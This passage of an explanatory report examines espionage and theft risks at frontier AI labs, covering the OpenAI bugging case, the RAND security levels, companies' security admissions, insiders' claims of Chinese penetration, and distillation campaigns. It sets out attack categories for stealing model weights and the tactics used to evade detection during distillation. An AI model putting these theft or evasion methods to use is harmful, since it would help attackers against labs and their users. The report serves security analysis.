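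OpenAI found the recorder on September 30, 2026, and concluded that someone had planted it a few days earlier. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) summarizes the criminal complaint. The room had no camera at the time, but other cameras in the building had recorded Alfozan near it about six times in September. He had also used a workplace software tool to ask about meeting rooms and their capacities and calendars. OpenAI then put a camera in the room, and the FBI says the camera filmed him entering and checking behind the television.

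That footage is from October 5. That day, security staff searched a bag Alfozan had left in a printer room and found a second recorder, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI employee arrested for allegedly hiding recording device in executive meeting room* (2026). OpenAI gradually cut off his access during the investigation. The FBI arrested him on October 9, and the company fired him.

It is unclear whether anyone obtained useful information. OpenAI's security team could not read the data on the first recorder because it was encrypted. The company said it had no indication that Alfozan had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data. But the meetings were confidential, so a recording could have done harm even if he had not accessed or taken any of that material.

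The complaint does not allege spying or name a foreign government. Prosecutors raised a possible Saudi connection later, in a memo asking the court to keep Alfozan in custody. They wrote that he was in frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family, who had repeatedly tried to recruit him for an AI venture in Saudi Arabia. Alfozan had answered that he would not leave OpenAI until his stock vested. The day after his arrest, his wife and son flew out of the United States on tickets that a Saudi military official had booked and paid for, according to Newsday's *Ex-OpenAI worker accused of bugging conference room planned to fly* (2026).

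Alfozan's lawyers said he had bought one-way tickets for the family more than two weeks before the recorder was allegedly planted, because the couple wanted to spend his paternity leave in Saudi Arabia. He had lived in the United States for 15 years and had a citizenship interview scheduled for November. But the judge, Alex Tse, thought he might flee. The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case* reports that Tse was also troubled by a letter from the Saudi consulate in Los Angeles offering to pay Alfozan's entire bond, which he compared to a blank check. On October 19, Tse ordered Alfozan held.

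Prosecutors did not commit to a motive. In a filing quoted in Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026), they said Alfozan's conduct was criminal whether he wanted to improve his own business prospects, help a foreign government, or both. A business motive is plausible, since his LinkedIn profile listed him as a part-time partner at a Saudi venture capital firm. The Saudi government's help after the arrest is weak evidence that it directed him beforehand, because governments often help citizens in trouble abroad. The earlier contacts with the royal family member are more relevant, but prosecutors have described only an attempt to hire him.

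Alfozan's lawyers said prosecutors had admitted finding no new evidence that he was stealing trade secrets, and none to support the speculation that he was an unregistered Saudi agent. Prosecutors replied that the defense was wrong to assume the investigation was complete, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). On November 24, Tse agreed to release him on a $1 million bond with an ankle monitor. Tse remarked that the case before him was not, at that point, about spying, according to Deccan Chronicle's *US Judge Orders Release of Saudi Engineer in OpenAI Case* (2026).

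Alfozan still faces one charge, of using or trying to use a device to intercept conversations, which carries up to five years in prison. His trial is due to begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026).

### Palantir and Nvidia

Constantin mentions a Russian charged with stalking staff at Palantir, which sells data-analysis software to governments and companies. The case has added to concern about espionage at AI companies, but the charge is unproven and the case is not known to involve stolen AI secrets. A foreign service might stalk employees to find people it could recruit or threaten.

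US officials also reportedly believe that a Chinese agent targeted Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia. China denies it. If the officials are right, China tried to get close to someone with exceptional knowledge of the chip industry. That would not mean that Huang did anything wrong or that the agent learned any secrets.

### Personal gain or a foreign state

| Case | Access | What the person took or allegedly sought | Time before the company noticed | Evidence of a foreign state | Legal position |
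|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ding, Google | Engineer with access to internal documents | About 14,000 pages on AI chips and data centers | About 19 months | Judge found it insufficient | Convicted of theft, sentenced to just under a year |
| Li, xAI | One of the first engineers | Code and other secrets, according to xAI | Weeks, according to xAI | None alleged | Civil suit; judge dismissed the related suit against OpenAI |
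| Unnamed hacker, OpenAI | Outsider | Details from staff discussions | Not public | OpenAI believed there was no link | OpenAI did not tell the FBI |
| Alfozan, OpenAI | Engineer barred from the room | Recordings of executive meetings | A few days | Saudi contacts alleged, no spying charged | Pleaded not guilty, trial due in January 2027 |

Ding is the only person in the table whom a court has convicted, and the conviction that stands is for theft. These cases are evidence of how an employee or a hacker could get at secrets that a government would want, but they don't prove that foreign governments have spies inside AI companies.

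Private theft and state espionage are also harder to separate in practice than in court. If Zhisuan had built a copy of Google's platform, the Chinese government might have benefited, for example as a customer or investor, whatever Ding was thinking in April 2023. A court has to decide whether a defendant is guilty of a particular crime, which can depend on intent at a particular moment. A lab or an intelligence agency also wants to know where the stolen material could end up, and the thief's motive matters less to that question.

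A foreign service may also use someone's private ambitions without that person thinking of it as spying. Even a genuine job offer or investment can give the recruiter a reason to ask about an employer's methods. Most of the atomic spies acted from political belief, but the known motives in the AI cases are money and careers.

This difference might partly reflect who gets caught. People who steal for profit eventually have to use what they took, for example by starting a company or joining a rival, and that draws attention. Google looked into Ding's old uploads after he appeared before investors, and xAI found the alleged copying after Li had quit. Someone who believed in a cause could hand over the same files and stay quietly in the job, as Fuchs did for years.

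### Why the known cases are not a count

A theft becomes a public case only if the company notices it, understands what happened and decides to tell someone. Even then, prosecutors may not bring charges. OpenAI noticed its intruder in 2023 and told its staff, but the public learned of it more than a year later, and only because people talked to a newspaper. Companies may keep quiet because news of a theft could worry customers and investors or help the next thief.

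Some attempts also end too early to produce a court case. According to Constantin, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that people using false identities have tried to get jobs there. If a recruiter turns such an applicant away, nobody may ever find out whether the person was a foreign agent, a fraudster or someone who just wanted a salary.

Governments can have their own reasons for keeping spy cases quiet. The United States never tried Theodore Hall because a trial would have revealed its codebreaking. If an intelligence agency learned today from an intercepted message that a lab employee was spying, it might prefer to watch the person or have the company quietly reassign them. A list of prosecutions from the late 1940s would have missed Hall, and a list from the 2020s could have similar gaps.

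The cases that become public are skewed too. They overrepresent people who copied documents, because copying thousands of files leaves records in a company's logs, and underrepresent people who passed on algorithmic secrets by word of mouth. They also overrepresent careless people. Ding uploaded company documents to an account in his own name, and Alfozan allegedly left a recorder in the same bag as his wallet. A trained agent would probably have avoided both mistakes.

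An invented example shows how large this effect could be. Suppose ten amateurs and ten trained agents of foreign services are stealing secrets from AI labs, and investigators have a 50 percent chance of catching each amateur but only a 5 percent chance of catching each agent. On average they would catch five amateurs, and they would probably catch no agents. Foreign services would then seem to the public to have no part in the thefts, although half of the thieves worked for them.

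Prosecutors' choices can bias the sample in the other direction, toward foreign cases. In April 2025 Chhabria said he could not "shake the feeling" that the government would not have charged Ding if a different country had been involved, according to Law360's *USA v. Ding*. If investigators look harder at employees with ties to China, they will find more thefts among them even if other employees steal just as often. A lab therefore cannot use the known cases to estimate how much more likely a Chinese or Saudi employee is to steal than an American one.

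The time it took to detect each theft is also misleading. It ranged from a few days to 19 months, but the table includes only detected thefts, so one that began in 2024 and is still going on undetected would not appear. Most of the known atomic spies went undetected for years, so an average detection time calculated in 1946 would have been far too short.

For the same reasons, the number of cases cannot show whether AI labs have more or fewer spies than the Manhattan Project did. The Army's list of about 100 suspected cases is far longer than the public list for AI companies, but Army surveillance picked up many suspicious contacts that a private employer would miss. The Army also counted suspicions, most of which would never have reached a court or a newspaper.

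A single case is enough to show that a weakness exists. An employee of one of the world's largest technology companies used ordinary software to copy confidential documents for about a year, and the company did not notice until months after he had stopped. A hacker read discussions among OpenAI's staff about new technology. A foreign service with more patience and money could presumably have done at least as well.

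The cases also show that companies can catch some thieves. OpenAI found the recorder within days, and if xAI's account is right, xAI found the copying in its logs within weeks. Both were faster than Google was with Ding. But three cases at different companies, involving different kinds of theft, are too few to show that detection is improving.

### Whether anyone has stolen a frontier model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no publicly known theft of a frontier lab's model weights by a foreign state, and none has become public since. Ding took documents about hardware and software, and the hacker who broke into OpenAI did not reach the models. Chinese companies have distilled American models, but distillation does not give them the weights.

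The public might see little evidence of a successful theft, because the lab would still have its model and the thief could run the copy in private. If a state released a suspiciously similar model, outsiders would struggle to tell whether the state had stolen the weights, copied the methods or trained on the original model's answers.

The lack of known cases of model weight theft is still some evidence that it hasn't happened. Moving such large files out of a monitored network is more likely to leave a trace than taking a few documents. A lab that discovered the loss would have strong reasons to call in the government, and many people would soon know. The lack of known cases is much weaker evidence that algorithmic secrets haven't been stolen, because their theft need not leave any trace.

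## Security reviews, company disclosures and insiders' testimony

Court cases reveal only thefts that were discovered, while security reviews assess which attackers a lab could keep out, whether or not anyone has tried. The usual scale for these reviews comes from RAND, a nonprofit research organization with long ties to US national security. In December 2026, two people familiar with recent assessments said that OpenAI and Anthropic fell short of the levels meant to stop government hackers. Some former lab employees and outside investigators say that Chinese spies are probably already inside the labs.

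### How RAND rates a lab's defenses

RAND (2024) published the scale in a study of how to protect model weights. Sella Nevo and five co-authors interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior or security staff at frontier AI companies, twelve were security specialists from government and industry, four were independent AI experts who had worked at frontier labs, and two specialized in insider threats. One co-author, Dan Lahav, is chief executive of the AI security company Irregular, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, the company's page about the study.

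The researchers first listed 38 ways somecould steal weights, in nine groups. They included a method if they found a real attack that had used it, if most of the experts who commented thought it likely to emerge, or if several experts said it had been used in attacks that are not public.

| Kind of attack | Examples |
|---|---|
| Running unauthorized code | Exploiting software flaws, including ones the maker has not found |
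| Misusing credentials | Tricking staff, cracking passwords |
| Undermining access controls | Hidden backdoors, faulty encryption |
| Avoiding the main defenses | Finding a less protected copy of the weights |
| Attacks specific to AI | Planting flaws in AI software, distillation |
| Unusual access to data or networks | Wiretaps, picking up signals that equipment gives off |
| Physical access | Planted devices, armed break-ins, military takeover |
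| Supply chain | Compromising equipment, outside software or vendors |
| Human intelligence | Bribery, extortion, placing a candidate in a job |

The experts then estimated, on a scale from 1 to 5, how likely different kinds of attackers were to succeed with each method against an average technology company with ordinary defenses. The researchers combined the scores into rough central estimates, disregarding any claim that an attack was impossible if someone had already carried it out. Finally, they assigned defenses against methods that even amateurs could plausibly use to the first level, and defenses against methods that only governments could plausibly use to the fourth or fifth.

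Jeffrey Ladish, a former member of Anthropic's security team, described the levels in plain terms in his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*. The table combines his account with RAND's.

| Level | Attackers it should stop |
|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs |
| SL2 | Opportunists, such as ransomware gangs and senders of mass phishing emails |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, and insiders such as disgruntled employees |
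| SL4 | Less capable states, and leading states for which the lab is not a priority |
| SL5 | The most capable states, when they badly want this lab's weights |

The gap between SL3 and SL5 is large. Ladish gave Lapsus$, a loosely organized group with many apparently teenage members, as an example of the attackers SL3 should stop. In 2022 the group broke into Nvidia by tricking people and took source code and 71,000 employees' usernames and passwords. His example for SL5 was China's theft of 22 million records, including security clearance applicants' questionnaires, from the US government's personnel office.

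The ratings are expert opinion, and the experts agreed most about the weaker attackers. Their views varied widely on bribery, planted employees, break-ins and supply chains, and on what the most capable states can do. The ratings are therefore least certain for the attackers a lab would most need to worry about. However, the experts generally agreed that insiders were a significant risk and that labs should work hard to reduce it.

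### What SL4 and SL5 would require

In 2024, RAND advised labs to take some fairly ordinary security measures most urgently. These were to keep model weights on a few monitored systems, give fewer people access to the weights, set up insider-threat programs and hire outside testers who imitate real attackers. RAND thought labs could do most of this within about a year, but found that they had not yet done it comprehensively.

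Keeping out a capable state would take further measures. RAND suggested physical limits on how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights, special hardware that lets people use a model without copying it, and isolated networks for training and research. Limiting the transfer speed works because the weight files are so large. At one megabyte a second, a two-terabyte file takes about 23 days to transfer, which gives the lab time to notice. The limit would not stop someone from sending out a short description of a training method, which would take almost no time at the same speed.

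RAND concluded that no one could yet protect a model connected to the internet from the most capable attackers, and that developing the necessary defenses might take five years. Ladish guessed that SL5 would cost a company about a third of its total budget, though he warned that his estimate was not well calibrated.

Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied security at OpenAI and Anthropic, says the companies would have to isolate their systems from outside networks, control their supply chains more tightly and limit what employees can access. According to Mehta, these measures could slow AI model development. Researchers who can no longer browse a colleague's code or run a test on any available machine will get less done.

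A lab that slows its research to improve security may fall behind competitors that don't, while the whole country shares the benefit. In Situational Awareness, Leopold Aschenbrenner argued that the United States would come out ahead even if security slowed research by 10 percent, since it would keep 90 percent of its rate of progress as an advantage over China instead of losing the whole advantage to theft. His figures are illustrative, and the case for accepting a slowdown is weaker if theft would erase much less than the whole American lead.

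RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the scale to algorithmic secrets ("insights"). It identifies 44 ways to steal them and defines five new levels that supplement the weight levels. A lab still has to protect its weights, because someone who obtains them can work out some of the methods used to make the model.

Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the computing power an AI model needed to reach a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a rival that stole two years' worth of unpublished improvements, and had found none of them itself, could reach the same performance with an eighth of the computing power it would otherwise need.

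The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted thought human spying and staff carelessness were highly feasible routes for attackers at every skill level, including amateurs. Under the two highest security levels, researchers might therefore have to work in shielded, isolated facilities, go through government-standard vetting and accept limits on travel and communication. Labs may be unable to do some of this without the government's help. The central principle is compartmentalization, which Oppenheimer resisted inside Los Alamos.

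### The December 2026 ratings

The Financial Times, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026, that OpenAI and Anthropic were at or just below SL3 (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A lab at SL3 should be able to keep out criminal gangs but could not count on stopping skilled hackers who work for a government. Reuters said it could not independently verify the report, and neither company immediately answered its questions.

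Anthropic did reply to the Financial Times, disputing its characterization of the assessments and saying that RAND had carried them out without access to Anthropic's internal systems. The objection is reasonable, because outsiders may not know about defenses that a company keeps quiet and could rate its security too low. But they may also miss weaknesses that only an employee or a tester on the network would find, and so rate it too high. Faisal does not describe the tests or findings behind the ratings.

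Rosen was slightly harsher, telling the Financial Times that the two companies were "not even fully" at SL3, which she called well below what they need against a highly capable state like China. She wants the government to help by giving labs classified threat assessments and specialized expertise.

Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency, was more concerned about a mismatch between the dangers the labs describe and what they are willing to spend on cybersecurity. She said they "should frankly be required to do a lot more." In their quoted remarks, neither Neuberger nor Rosen claims that China has stolen a model.

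RAND thanks Neuberger among the experts who contributed ideas to the scale, so she is not entirely independent of it. RAND also thanks Jason Clinton, who led Anthropic's security team, so critics of the labs were not the only people who shaped the scale.

Other specialists have made similar estimates. Ladish guessed in February 2024 that most labs were between SL2 and SL3. In *Security*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, Lisa Thiergart said she thought most labs were finishing SL2 and moving solidly into SL3, and that some very advanced ones might be starting on SL4. She noted that no lab had stated its level publicly. *Closing the AI Security Gap* (2026) puts frontier companies broadly at SL3.

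Taken at face value, these estimates mean that labs have risen by at most about one level since early 2024. That seems slow given that Anthropic's security team had already grown from two part-time members in 2022 to a few dozen people by the time Ladish spoke. But each level covers a wide range, so a lab could improve a lot without reaching the next one. Attackers have also had time to improve.

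### What the companies admit

Anthropic's own account of its security is not much more reassuring than the ratings it disputes. The company now publishes regular risk reports. The second, released in August 2026, has 186 pages and covers February to July of that year, according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's review of the report.

In the report, Anthropic described its current safeguards as not covering sophisticated insiders or state hackers who chain together previously unknown software flaws, both of which it treated as "out of scope". It wrote that its security was not good enough for models at least as capable as Claude Opus 4, that no frontier developer met the necessary standard, and that it was investing heavily to meet it.

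Anthropic's safety policy has used "sophisticated insiders" more broadly than for the trained agents the phrase may suggest. The policy defined the term by access, to cover people who had standing access to the systems that process model weights or who could request temporary access. Readers of the policy have disagreed about how many people this includes and whether some of them work for other companies. On a broad reading, the excluded group could contain engineers with no training in espionage.

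This matters for the December ratings too, because RAND counts insiders among the attackers that SL3 should stop. A lab whose defenses don't cover some of its best-placed insiders would probably not fully meet SL3, which is roughly what Rosen said. However, Anthropic and RAND may distinguish ordinary from sophisticated insiders differently.

Anthropic's admission is better evidence than an accusation from outside, because the company knows its own systems and has commercial reasons to appear secure. It also has some reason to stress how hard state hackers are to stop, since that makes its weakness look like the whole industry's problem, but it could have said less. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, credits Anthropic with revealing alarming facts it did not have to disclose, and says he came away somewhat more positive about the company, assuming it was not leaving out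 the worst.

The August report also describes a security failure that Anthropic learned of only through an outside tip in April 2026. A few contractors at companies that label its data had exploited a flaw to get a key to models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks the key gave them access to Mythos Preview, a restricted model that is among Anthropic's most capable, and they used it. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody took weights or customer data or broke into its core network, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

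A few months later, researchers from Hacktron, a small firm in India, broke into OpenAI with the help of Claude, as CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reported in September. *AI cybersecurity risks explode as Claude used to break into ChatGPT* (Rao, 2026) notes that they were taking part in a bug-hunting program. Their success suggests that a foreign intelligence service with far more people and money could also find a way in somewhere, though reaching the weights would be a further step.

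Anthropic's other main disclosure is its S-1, the document a company files with US regulators before selling shares to the public. Anthropic says there that it expects foreign governments and other attackers to try harder to reach its latest models as the models get better at hacking. It also acknowledges that it has gone ahead with projects despite "known limitations or gaps in our defenses" and may do so again, according to *All the security risks Anthropic is worried about before its IPO* (Johnson, 2026).

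Investors can sue a company that leaves out a serious risk, so lawyers tend to list everything that might go wrong. A general warning about foreign governments in an S-1 is therefore weak evidence that those governments are doing anything in particular. The statement Constantin reported, that people with false identities have applied for jobs, is stronger evidence because it describes something that has already happened, though it does not show whether any of them were hired.

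Andrew Yoon, head of research at the nonprofit CivAI, told Johnson that Anthropic was moving ahead almost as fast as possible despite the risks it had listed. He thinks the company has consistently put profit before safety. Anthropic says in the filing that it is improving its security and that it must balance safety against commercial goals and competition.

Labs also publish policies that tie security to what their models can do. Anthropic and OpenAI issued their first ones in 2023. Google DeepMind followed in 2024 with its Frontier Safety Framework, which set out security levels from 0 to 4. In Aschenbrenner's reading, a lab needed level 3 to defend against a country like North Korea and level 4 to have any chance against a top-priority operation by the most capable states. Google DeepMind put itself at level 0, although he thought it might have the best security of any lab.

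That admission dates from 2024 and is weak evidence of Google DeepMind's defenses now. In policies of this kind, companies also only promise when they will strengthen their security, and someone has to inspect their systems to find out whether they did. RAND's researchers wanted a common scale partly because outsiders find it hard to tell from such policies how secure a lab is.

### Aschenbrenner's warning

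While working at OpenAI, Aschenbrenner wrote an internal memo criticizing its security. The company fired him in 2024, allegedly for leaking sensitive information, though he has disputed that what he shared was sensitive. Situational Awareness, which he published that June, said that labs did almost no background checks and barely separated one team's secrets from another's.

As a researcher, he could see for himself whether colleagues discussed secret work at parties and whether he could open documents he did not need. He would have known much less about other labs, or about any monitoring that OpenAI kept secret from its staff. His dispute with the company gave him a reason to criticize it, but he had raised his concerns before it fired him.

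He predicted that within 12 to 24 months American labs would leak to the Chinese Communist Party breakthroughs essential to artificial general intelligence, or AI that matches people at most mental work. That period ended in mid-2026, and nobody has shown publicly whether the leaks happened. Chinese progress alone cannot show whether they did, because Chinese labs can make discoveries themselves and learn from American labs without spying.

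Aschenbrenner also cited an unnamed security expert who thought China could probably steal the most important weights if this were its top priority, even after a private company's crash program to improve security. But Aschenbrenner doubted that China had made AI such a priority yet. He also thought that stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would not help China much. His essay is mainly a forecast of what a determined state would do later, and it does not prove that spies had already succeeded.

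He quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who said he assumed that American labs were "fully penetrated" and that China was downloading their research every night.

### Gladstone AI's claim that spies are inside

Jeremie and Edouard Harris of Gladstone AI, a firm that studies the national security risks of AI, have made the broadest accusation. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) says that the Chinese Communist Party had "almost certainly" penetrated all the frontier labs, and that other countries probably had too.

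The investigation took a year and included interviews with more than 100 people, among them lab researchers and executives, intelligence professionals and former government hackers. These interviews gave it a wider view than any single employee would have. Most of the sources are anonymous, and parts of the published text are blacked out. The anonymity is understandable, since lab employees may risk their jobs by talking and intelligence officers may not be free to say what they know, but it prevents readers from checking whether a source saw a theft or only heard about one.

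The most serious allegation came from an earlier Gladstone investigation, which ended in early 2024. Lab insiders told the firm that states were regularly stealing the weights of leading models. If true, this is the most important fact about espionage at AI labs, and it is missing from the public record. But the passage reporting the claim gives no model, date or thief, and for the claim to be true, the labs or the government must have kept every case secret.

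According to RAND, the weights of at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time had leaked by 2024. RAND cites a Meta language model that appeared online in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral. Both leaks were public, and RAND does not attribute either to a state.

Some of the Harrises' other evidence doesn't fully support their conclusion. One researcher told them of a running joke that his lab was the leading Chinese AI lab, because "probably" everything it did was being spied on. A former executive at the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that works with technology companies, spoke of how compromised one lab "might be." Both men plainly thought the danger was real, but neither described a known spy.

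The Harrises also cite public incidents. Chinese hackers sent deceptive emails to OpenAI staff, state-backed hackers stole a Microsoft key that opened customers' encrypted data, and an engineer took AI secrets from Google. Given these incidents, further attempts are likely. None of them shows that a Chinese agent was working inside a frontier lab, and the judge in the Google case later overturned the espionage convictions.

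Many of the labs' researchers are Chinese nationals, and the Harrises say that the Chinese Communist Party uses family and financial ties to press people into supplying information. Such pressure would give China more ways to approach employees at the labs than at most American companies. The number who agree to supply information is unknown, and a person's nationality is not evidence that he or she has done so.

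Harris and Harris have an interest in the conclusion, because their report sets out how the government might run and protect a national project to build superintelligence. Poor security at private labs strengthens the case for such a project. They do acknowledge that most labs had improved their security somewhat since 2024. They also quote a former OpenAI researcher who thought executives knew that China had probably got in but did not care. He added that he was guessing at their thinking and had no direct knowledge of it.

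### Coxon's estimate and the congressional hearing

In October 2026 Jacob Coxon, a former Anthropic researcher, said he was 90 percent sure there were Chinese spies at both OpenAI and Anthropic. The Indian newspaper Mathrubhumi (2026) reports that he also said China could hack American AI companies and steal their technology. Coxon could have seen how Anthropic treated its secrets. But companies normally don't tell research staff about investigations of suspected spies, and he would have learned little at Anthropic about who works at OpenAI.

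Someone could arrive at 90 percent without knowing of any particular spy. Suppose a lab has 5,000 employees and each has an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of secretly working for China. The probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − 1/2,000)^5,000, or about 92 percent. If the chance for each employee is 1 in 50,000, the probability falls to about 10 percent. The result depends almost entirely on the chance assumed for each employee, which nobody outside an intelligence service, and perhaps nobody inside one, can measure.

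One spy might also learn very little. An office manager and the head of model training are counted the same in the calculation, though only the head of model training could hand over a training method. Even if Coxon is right, a lab would still need to know where the spy worked and what they could access.

In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that US agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology, according to *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (DiMolfetta, 2026). Their warning deserves more weight than an outsider's guess because they may have seen classified evidence, but the public cannot check that evidence. They may also favor larger roles for the agencies they know. A warning that spies are targeting the labs is mainly about attempts, which can go on for years without success.

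The chief executive of Strider, an intelligence company that advises businesses on foreign threats, has made a similar claim. According to Constantin, he told the Financial Times that states target big technology companies "in the same way" as they target countries. He probably sees many attempts in his work, but he also sells protection against them.

### From vulnerability to penetration

A capable state could very likely get into a frontier lab. Anthropic excludes the most dangerous attackers from those its safeguards are meant to stop, outside specialists rate the labs' security at a level designed to stop criminals, and a small team of researchers broke into OpenAI. It is debatable how hard it would be to reach the weights, and whether a given lab is slightly above or below SL3. But neither the companies, their critics nor RAND claim that any frontier lab has reached SL5.

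These people may all be right, but their agreement is weaker evidence than half a dozen separate investigations would be, because they have been reading and consulting one another. Aschenbrenner called RAND's study the best public guide to the problem, Neuberger contributed to it, and Ladish said that talking to its authors had greatly influenced his thinking. The Harrises discuss Aschenbrenner's firing and essay at length.

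Evidence that a spy has got in would have to be more specific, such as a payment, an intercepted message, a copied file in a foreign government's hands or a confession. Investigators had such evidence against Fuchs, whose name was on a report that Soviet intelligence had received. The public statements about AI labs contain nothing nearly as specific, and another low rating would not change that.

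The lack of proof is not very reassuring either. Ladish compared leaked lists of the National Security Agency's targets with the intrusions that victims had disclosed, and concluded that most state attacks never come to light. In 2024 he expected that states had already stolen weights and other important secrets from AI companies, based on how such operations usually go rather than on a theft he knew about. His reasoning makes an undiscovered theft plausible but cannot show which lab was affected or what was stolen.

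Whether labs should pay for much stronger protection is a separate dispute. RAND notes a lively debate over how much security different models need, if any, since some of their abilities may be available elsewhere. A lab can decide that its most dangerous model needs better protection without proof of a spy, but the claim that China already has the model requires proof, and none has been made public so far.

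## What leaves AI labs without a spy

A rival can learn a lot about a frontier lab's work without an insider or a break-in. It can read the lab's papers, hire its former staff, download models that other companies give away, and question the lab's own products. Much of this is legal, though some of it breaks a company's terms of use, and US officials say some may amount to theft. A Chinese lab that catches up quickly may therefore not have needed spies.

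### Published research and departing staff

Google researchers published the transformer, the design behind nearly all large language models, in 2017. Frontier labs now keep most of their training methods secret, but their announcements can still help a rival. In September 2024 OpenAI released an early version of o1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. The company hid the full reasoning from users, but the release showed that the approach worked, much as the Smyth Report showed Soviet engineers which methods had succeeded. Four months later DeepSeek, a Chinese lab, released its own reasoning model, R1, and published a paper on its training that American labs could read too.

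Employees who change jobs can explain what published papers leave out. California, home to most of the labs, voids most contracts that would stop someone from joining a competitor. Departing employees must still protect their old employer's trade secrets, but they keep their sense of which ideas are promising. Unlike a stolen document, a new hire can also adapt a method to the new employer's problems. There is no good measure of how much knowledge moves between labs this way.

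### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is more useful to a rival than most papers because the rival can run it on their own machines, retrain it, remove its safeguards and study how it works. But they do not learn everything the developer knew. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the data recipe that the standard definition of open-source AI requires. A rival who downloads such a model still has to work out how to build its successor.

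Open releases also reduce what a spy could add. A government that can download a good model for free gains little by stealing an equally good closed model. It would gain more from a much better closed model, or from the methods used to build it.

*US and Chinese AI labs are quietly building on each other's models* (Hsiao, July 2026) reported that prominent American developers were, in turn, building products on Chinese open models.

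### How distillation works

Distillation lets a developer copy skills from a closed model through its public interface. The developer sends a strong "teacher" model many questions, collects the answers, discards the bad ones and trains a "student" model on the rest.

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give a probability to every possible next token. Suppose the teacher answered a question x with the tokens y₁, y₂, … yₙ. Training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

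L = −[log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, … yₙ₋₁)]

where p is the probability that the student gives to the teacher's next token. If the student gives that token a probability of 0.5, it adds 0.69 to the total. If the student gives it 0.9, it adds only 0.11. Over many answers, the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher would have written, including the intermediate steps if the teacher shows them.

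Even a small set of one model's answers can be useful for training another. AsiaOne's *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), a Reuters story, describes a November 2024 paper from Shanghai Jiao Tong University. The researchers selected about 5,000 answers from o1, translated them with another OpenAI model, and assembled 10,750 examples in two languages. They used these to further train a model from the Chinese company Alibaba. A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that the appeal was that a team pays for a difficult answer once and can then keep training on it.

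Distillation yields less than a theft of the weights would.

| | Stolen weights | Distillation |
|---|---|---|
| What the rival gets | The complete model | A student that imitates the teacher on the kinds of questions the rival asked |
| What the rival must supply | Chips to run the model | A capable model of its own, and chips to train it |
| Models within reach | Any, including unreleased ones | Only those the rival can question |
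| Training methods | Some clues | Fewer clues, mostly from any reasoning the teacher shows |
| Safeguards | The rival can remove them | The student need not have any |
| Traces left at the lab | Possibly a large file transfer | Accounts, payments and questions |

A thief with the weights could also distill the model more effectively than a customer can. The thief would see the probability the model assigns to every possible token at each step, while a customer usually sees only the chosen token. The thief could also query the model without limit and without the lab noticing.

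Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, acknowledged some of these limits in an April 2026 memo. He wrote that foreign companies could not replicate the full capabilities of American models through distillation, but could sell similar models more cheaply and strip out the safeguards, according to the Washington Examiner's *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026). Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026) reports that he also argued the abilities gained might not last as labs got better at blocking distillation. Distillation does not require an agent inside the lab, though the Examiner's headline calls it espionage.

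### The accusations against Chinese companies

In February 2026, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each said they had been victims of distillation campaigns. According to Lawfare, Anthropic counted 16 million exchanges between Chinese labs and its Claude models through 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and Google described an attack that sent 100,000 queries to its Gemini model. Anthropic's figures give an average of fewer than 700 exchanges per account. A busy programmer could send that many, so a lab has to look for patterns across accounts.

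The companies have an interest in restricting their competitors, and only they hold the full logs. Even so, a count from logs is better evidence than a former employee's guess at the number of spies. The logs record how many answers somebody took, but not how much those answers improved a Chinese model.

The US government made a broader accusation on September 8 in a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI said that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness." The agencies called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

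The agencies described how the companies avoided detection:

- They spread requests over the labs' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide who is asking.
- They used a gray market of proxies, which the agencies call "transfer stations," to get around bans on customers in China.
- They bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among developers.
- They switched automatically to another route when a lab blocked one, and checked the answers for signs that the lab was deliberately making them worse.

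The agencies say some of the companies also extracted the models' step-by-step reasoning, which can be more useful than answers alone for training another model. They allege that Moonshot used Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi K3 model.

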